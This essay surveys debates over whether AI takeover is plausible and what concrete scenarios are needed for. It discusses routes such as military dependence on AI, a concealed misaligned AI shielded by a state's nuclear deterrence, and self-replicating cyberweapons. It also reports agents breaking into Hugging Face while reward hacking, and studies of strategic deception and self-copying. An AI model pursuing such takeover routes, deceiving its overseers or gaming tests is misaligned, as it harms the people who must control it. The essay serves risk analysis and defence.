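Steckler was answering a view he finds widespread among people who work on AI safety. He cites several versions, including a recent LessWrong post titled "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over". In the most common version, he says, armed forces build drones and other weapons, put AI in control of them, and then lose them to it.

Cotra explained why armies might come to rely on AI in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on it to find and repair security flaws fast enough. Cotra expects people to need it against fraud, propaganda and armed drones too, until every country's military depends wholly on AI to defend against everyone else's.

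The AI systems running different countries' armed forces would probably have similar training, so they might have similar faults. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments even though their goals differed.

Much of an army's dependence on AI could come from software, which it can adopt without replacing its tanks. Steckler's examples of slow procurement therefore count more against a robot army than against an army that can't plan, supply itself or defend its networks without AI. But Cotra has to show that the dependence would be complete, because an army that uses AI for planning but can still operate without it, even badly, could fight back.

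The speed of combat might remove that option. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez about a possible future in which combat becomes "just too fast for humans to respond" and people have to leave the decisions to machines. He also worried about how anyone would end such a war. Commanders who kept a human in every decision could lose to an enemy who didn't, so each side might give up control without wanting to. An agreement could prevent this if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

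Cotra also thinks faster AI progress would widen the gap between companies. The leading American developers are currently about two months apart. At twice the usual rate of progress, that lead would equal four months of ordinary progress, and at ten times the usual rate it would equal twenty. One company's AI might then be so far ahead that no other system could defend against it, and governments would have to rely on that company for protection from its own product.

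If the company's managers used this position to seize power, it would not be an AI takeover, because humans would be in charge. But a misaligned AI inside the company could exploit the same dependence. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside body to check compliance. These measures would make it harder to turn a lead in capability into control, without making AI less capable.

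*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research group Epoch AI, quotes Cotra's prediction that a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing new technologies, it will probably have nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds the first part of her argument quite plausible, that AI will improve very quickly once it does all the AI research. But someone would still have to test and manufacture any weapon the improved AI designed, and the time this takes may shrink much less than the time needed to design it.

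Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a slower route to dominance, through economic growth. It says a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but that this is still "strikingly plausible". An AI would first have to gain control of such an economy, but it might then not need a surprise weapon, since it could outproduce its opponents.

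### Getting armed forces to stand down

An AI doesn't have to defeat two million troops if their commanders tell them not to fight. Steckler's third approach covers threats, extortion and persuasion, as well as control of something so dangerous that nobody dares to resist, such as the American nuclear arsenal.

Orders from the top may not be enough to control an army. During the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, elite units refused to storm the parliament building. An AI that makes threats also has to reveal itself, and people can then threaten to cut off the data centres and electricity it depends on. If it destroyed the people who keep its power on, it would lose too. Nuclear blackmail would therefore be very risky for an AI that couldn't yet look after itself, and its dependence on people would probably prevent a takeover by open threat until it had enough robots.

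Deterrence could work better for an AI that kept quiet. Suppose it operates inside a nuclear-armed country whose leaders rely on it and don't know, or don't believe, that it is misaligned. Even if other governments are sure it is dangerous, they can't bomb its data centres without risking a nuclear war. The country's weapons then protect the AI, even if it doesn't control them, during the building period, when it would otherwise be most exposed.

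That gives other countries a reason to act early. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* argues that would-be conquerors often succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and typically failed once they slowed down enough for the threatened states to form a coalition. By this reasoning, a dominant power is much less likely if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years.

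Physical delays can matter a great deal. If a takeover needs five years of visible factory-building, people have five years in which they might notice and stop it, though they might instead order more factories. Such a delay can prevent a takeover only if institutions use the time, so a critic who relies on physical delays is still relying on institutions.

### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the general form of the sceptics' argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans today have far more power than humans 10,000 years ago, mostly because of technology rather than better brains.

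The essay divides the usual story of catastrophe into two steps: an AI gains power by becoming more capable, and then it uses that power to do enormous harm. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep more capable AIs from gaining that power. They recommend methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and building in automatic cut-offs. They also expect adoption to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

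This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence turns into control by itself, but it matters less if people hand over the power. Dutch officials kept the country running under occupation in 1940, whereas companies and governments usually adopt AI because it saves them money or helps them against a rival. An AI that manages an army's supplies with its commanders' approval already has access to those supplies, while OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face.

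Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people often delegate power without losing it. A pilot lets the autopilot fly the plane and can still switch it off. The distinction between intelligence and power therefore rules out a takeover as long as people can withdraw the AI's access and carry on without it. Once they can't, a takeover becomes possible, even if they gave the access freely.

In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya made it hard for the shipping company Maersk to operate by wiping out much of its computer network, though its ships and cranes were undamaged. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and that the volume of goods had fallen by only about 20 percent because people worked by hand in the meantime. The attack had destroyed nearly every copy of the records that controlled access to the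 network, but by luck one survived in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked a server offline. Maersk's employees still knew how to move containers without the software, and by then nobody was trying to stop them from rebuilding the network.

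## What a concrete scenario is needed for

Maersk would have recovered more easily from the NotPetya cyberattack if it had deliberately kept an offline copy of the records that controlled access to its network. To see the need for one, a manager had to imagine an attack that destroyed every connected copy at once, but didn't have to foresee NotPetya itself. Choosing defences is one reason to ask for a scenario. People who ask how an AI would take over may also want to know whether a takeover is possible, how likely it is, or what signs would come before it. An answer to one of these questions may be useless to someone asking another.

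| What the asker wants | What would satisfy them | What the gap reply offers |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether takeover is possible | One coherent route | A reason to think that some route exists |
| To estimate its probability | A set of routes with weights | The AI's chance of winning if the gap is large, but not the chance that it is large |
| To choose defences | A threat model: who might attack, with what abilities, against what | Advice not to build a misaligned superintelligence |
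| To test the claim | Early signs that would count for or against it | A prediction about how the contest ends |

### Showing that takeover is possible

A single scenario, even a very unlikely one, can refute the claim that AI takeover is impossible. Its steps only have to be physically possible and consistent with each other. Marcus's tiny probability for *AI 2027* is therefore irrelevant to this claim, but titotal's doubts about the chemistry of Yudkowsky's microscopic machines are relevant.

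Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote scenarios because people in policy debates kept asking them "But how?" They sort every event in which AI leads to the deaths of all or nearly all humans by who meant to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In one scenario where nobody means to kill, robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers and consumers. Farming then pays less than covering the land with solar panels, and people starve. In another, rival countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and one border violation sets off a war that nobody can stop.

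The robot story becomes a takeover long before anyone starves, but the drone war need not become one, since the machines are following policies that people wrote. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories for the killer (a state, an institution, a person, an AI or nobody) cover every case only because they are so broad, and they don't tell a government what to guard.

The gap reply works well for this purpose. Anyone who accepts that a superintelligence would be far better than humans at acting as well as thinking has good reason to believe that some route to takeover exists. A coherent story is more useful to people who accept only that it would be better at thinking, because the story can show them how better thinking might lead to control.

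### Estimating how likely it is

To estimate the probability of a takeover from scenarios, the asker needs many routes, a weight for each and some idea of what they have in common. Another method uses no scenarios. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) started from groups of past events that resemble the arrival of human-level AI. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, he put the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and the chance that it gains control of the resources humans now hold between 5 and 60 percent.

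Those ranges are very wide, and they depend on whether one compares AI with earlier inventions, where there are no extinctions, or with the arrival of a more capable species, where there are many. Still, control came out far more likely than extinction, and reaching that useful result didn't require a concrete scenario.

The gap reply gives only part of what is needed to estimate the probability of an AI takeover. Two people who agree about what a large gap would do can still reach very different estimates if they disagree about how likely a large gap is.

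Scribner noted that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. The RAND researchers who looked for a way AI could kill everyone wrote in Scientific American that they doubted such predictions helped policymakers much. A probability alone doesn't help anyone decide what to do first, though it can help them decide how much to spend.

People who think the risk is low can also be asked for scenarios. *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* asks them which scenarios make up the rest of their probability. Humanity could survive because AI never becomes powerful enough, because people ban it in time, because its goals leave room for us, or because people detect and disable the dangerous systems. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent has to spread the other 99 percent over outcomes like these. If we assume a misaligned superintelligence that seeks control, most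 of that probability has to go to people or physical obstacles stopping it.

### Choosing defences

Defenders have limited money and staff, so they need to know where to put them. Arguments about takeover often don't help them decide, because the same exchange keeps repeating. Somebody proposes a route, such as microscopic machines, somebody else explains why it probably wouldn't work, and the proposer replies that the details never mattered. The same thing then happens with the next route.

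The case for thinking concretely is that people could use the details to decide which threats to work on first. If the most plausible stories end in engineered disease, starvation or missile launches, they could study which of these an AI would find easiest to cause. An AI may already be able to use some of these routes, and others may need watching in case they open later. The usual objection, that there are too many routes to block, is more convincing about takeover than about extinction. It may be wrong about extinction because few methods could cause it.

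Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that accounts of losing control of AI are mostly "vague". They argue that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others have shown that a catastrophe is conceivable, but haven't provided an evidence-based model of how a misaligned AI would turn its goals into large-scale damage. Without such a model, people could conclude that it is safe to wait for clearer signs.

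Dubber and Lazar's own threat model starts with states. A government might build AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself, because threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water gives it leverage. A small country might also want a system that retaliates even after an enemy has destroyed its leadership. If people lost control of such software, it could copy itself, whereas an armed robot would soon run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend keeping these cyberweapons away from rogue actors, researching ways to weaken them, and giving critical infrastructure backups that work without computers.

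None of this requires superintelligence, and manual backups would also help against human attackers. But Dubber and Lazar have modelled a disaster rather than a takeover. A program could cut off the power in several countries without controlling anything afterwards. Their objection also applies only to some purposes. A conceivable route to takeover is no basis for a defence budget, but it is what someone who thought takeover was impossible needs to see.

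Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for precision in the form of a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the harmful event, the exposure is the value of what it could harm, and the vulnerability is how susceptible that thing is to the event. Benthall thinks "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. He takes a more specific description from the writer Cal Newport, "dangerously equipped" agents working unsupervised on long tasks, but still asks how dangerously equipped they are. He argues that in stories about an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI may only make it arrive sooner, so people worried about that should be urgently serious about public health. If the fear is that AI itself will dominate humanity, Benthall wants to know where it would get energy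 and components, whether people could sabotage the supply, and who would pay its running costs.

Anyone planning a defence should want answers to those questions. But the formula suits floods better than opponents, because opponents can look for weak points. Suppose an organisation has ten systems. An attack on any of nine would succeed 1 percent of the time, and an attack on the tenth would succeed half the time. A threat that struck a system at random would succeed 5.9 percent of the time, while an opponent that could find the tenth would succeed 50 percent of the time. Making the other nine perfect would lower the random threat's success rate to 5 percent but leave the opponent's at 50 percent. A threat model therefore has to include how well the opponent can search for weaknesses, which is why the capability gap matters.

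The gap reply recommends one defence, which is to hold off building a superintelligence until somebody can give it the right goals. If the gap is as large as the reply's defenders expect, this may be the only defence that works. But it doesn't help a company decide how to monitor the agents it is already running, which was OpenAI's problem in the summer of 2026. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* listed the lack of a threat analysis of which capabilities an AI would need as one of the main gaps in the evidence. Morgan S's attack graph is an early attempt at such an analysis.

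### Making the claim testable

A claim is testable if some observations are more likely when it is true than when it is false. The gap reply predicts who wins in the end, but a failed AI takeover attempt would not refute it, because its proponents could say that the gap had been too small. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how large a gap is enough. A partial test would be to have successive AI models attack the same well-staffed network and measure how quickly the defenders' success rate falls. AISI's test in December came close to this, but nobody was defending the network.

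Other tests look for abilities and tendencies an AI would need. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes eight of these from existing threat models and rates 19 studies of them. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

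They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the strength of the evidence and isn't a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two studies of whether an AI could copy itself and keep running had conflicting results. The evidence was, on balance, against situational awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, partly because a model may have memorised the right answers.

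None of the studies scored high on how well their results carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since a realistic enough test would be irresponsible. Their evidence also covers only models available by mid-2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find out how a test was scored. This was much more realistic evidence of reward hacking, in which an AI pursues a high score in unintended ways, but the company had to deal with the consequences.

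The assessment covers only AI that actively seeks power. It doesn't consider cases where people gradually hand over decisions to AI, so it isn't evidence for or against gradual disempowerment.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and expects us to learn the answers only when it is too late. That may be true of whether an AI could beat a government, but earlier steps in a scenario can be tested in time, which is a good reason to date them. In Critch and Tsimerman's robot story, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, which looks too early given how much trouble robots still have handling cables and vegetables. But if a date is missed, the story might only happen later. Scenarios would be much easier to test if their writers also named something that would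 lead them to give the story up, such as robots doing most of the work for years while voters keep their influence.

### Who has to prove what

Much of the dispute is about who should have to supply a concrete scenario. Security engineers don't call a system safe just because nobody has described an attack on it. Cryptographers, for example, give little weight to a designer's failure to break their own cipher, and trust the cipher only after other experts have spent years trying and failing to break it.

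Some industries make the builder show that a system is safe. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Britain then began to require a safety case from the operators of offshore platforms, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that they have identified and controlled the major hazards. Under a rule like this, the operator has to show that an explosion is very unlikely, without the regulator first having to prove that one will happen.

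An operator can't show that an offshore platform is safe without imagining how it might explode. Moving the burden of proof to AI developers therefore still requires concrete scenarios, but the people who know the system best and profit from it would have to write them. If a developer couldn't describe how its AI might escape control, that would be a gap in its safety case and no longer a point in its favour.

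Engineers can also look for dangerous failures without first inventing an attack. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety-critical engineering to AI. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and map who controls what. They then ask how each control could fail: people might take the wrong action, act at the wrong time, stop too soon or not act at all. OpenAI's staff let their test run on after the June alarm and resumed it too soon in July. An engineer could have listed both failures beforehand without guessing that the agents would build a message board.

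The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI already names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition that covers much more than a permanent takeover.

Sceptics can reasonably answer that safety cases are demanded only of hazardous industries. Oil and gas were known to explode before anyone built the Piper Alpha platform, but no AI has taken over anything larger than some computer systems. People who want to shift the burden of proof still have to show that the hazard is credible, and describing a possible route to takeover is a first step.

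*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving justifies urgent research and precautions. This seems right for research and for cheap precautions such as better monitoring. Halting a whole industry would cost far more, and a government considering it would want to know whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent. Even the 1 percent estimate needs some support, because without it the same argument would apply to the secret society.

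Waiting for better evidence could leave governments unprepared, while acting early could waste money on the wrong precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* says that arguments which assume too much can do harm, because people may pay less attention to the danger that eventually arrives if it doesn't match them. An early precaution is therefore safer if it would help in many scenarios, as an off switch or a manual backup would.

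### Keeping the details secret

Some people who say they have a plausible scenario won't share it, mainly because it could help an attacker. Some also worry that AI developers would train models on the text, giving the plan to the systems it describes. Others withhold theirs because readers tend to focus on one route, imagine a way to block it, and stop worrying.

The reply to the worry about attackers is that governments and AI companies have probably already thought of most such routes, and that almost everyone else who read about one would be unable to carry it out. This works for routes that need an army or a data centre, but it is a poor argument about engineered diseases, because even a few readers able to make one could be too many. Dubber and Lazar published an outline of how an autonomous cyberattack could proceed, with a footnote discouraging independent researchers from using it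 as a guide to building one.

Secrecy also weakens the argument, because outsiders can't check a scenario they aren't allowed to read, and someone with no scenario could just as easily claim to have a secret one. Outsiders should therefore give an undisclosed scenario very little weight, however sincere its author is. They could give it more if independent experts, including some sceptics, read it in private and published their verdict. Software researchers already do something similar when they report a security flaw to the people who can fix it before telling the public.

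If the worry is that readers will fix on one route, publishing several routes is a better answer than publishing none.

### Whether detail changes minds

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts on particular dangers exchanged forecasts and arguments with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on shorter-term questions. The experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4 percent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the same figures.

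In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. For each question, they forecast the risk by 2100 if the answer was yes and if it was no. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about one point of the twenty-point gap.

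Several such signs together could shift a sceptic's estimate much further. Suppose each sign is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. Five independent signs of that strength would multiply the sceptic's odds by 243 (3^5), raising an estimate of 0.12 percent to about 23 percent. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the signs and their strength, which is difficult when they see the world so differently.

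Neither group moved far towards the other. Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that they disagreed mainly about the longer-term future and about who had the burden of proof. More detail about one route to takeover would not settle either disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article on the project, describes it as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

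Both projects show that well-informed people can argue for weeks or months and still disagree very widely. They don't show that concrete scenarios fail to persuade people, because neither project tested the effect of detail by giving a detailed scenario to one randomly chosen group and an abstract argument to another.

According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups of forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. This is a reason to trust their timing less, but it is little evidence about whether a very capable AI would defeat human institutions, because benchmarks don't test AI against opponents.

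The mathematician Timothy Gowers has become more concerned about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he used to worry more about climate change. He agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Jacob Tsimerman was setting up because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He can make that calculation without a concrete scenario, but the mathematicians would need some idea of the threat to know what to work on.

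Gowers had planned to build his post around Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios. By October he had learned about the more disturbing parts of the Hugging Face incident and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he wrote the post mostly as a reaction to the book. He is still far too uncertain to argue for a particular position, but he now thinks his earlier objections are the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. When he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. A detailed account of how an AI would beat an army would not have answered that objection.
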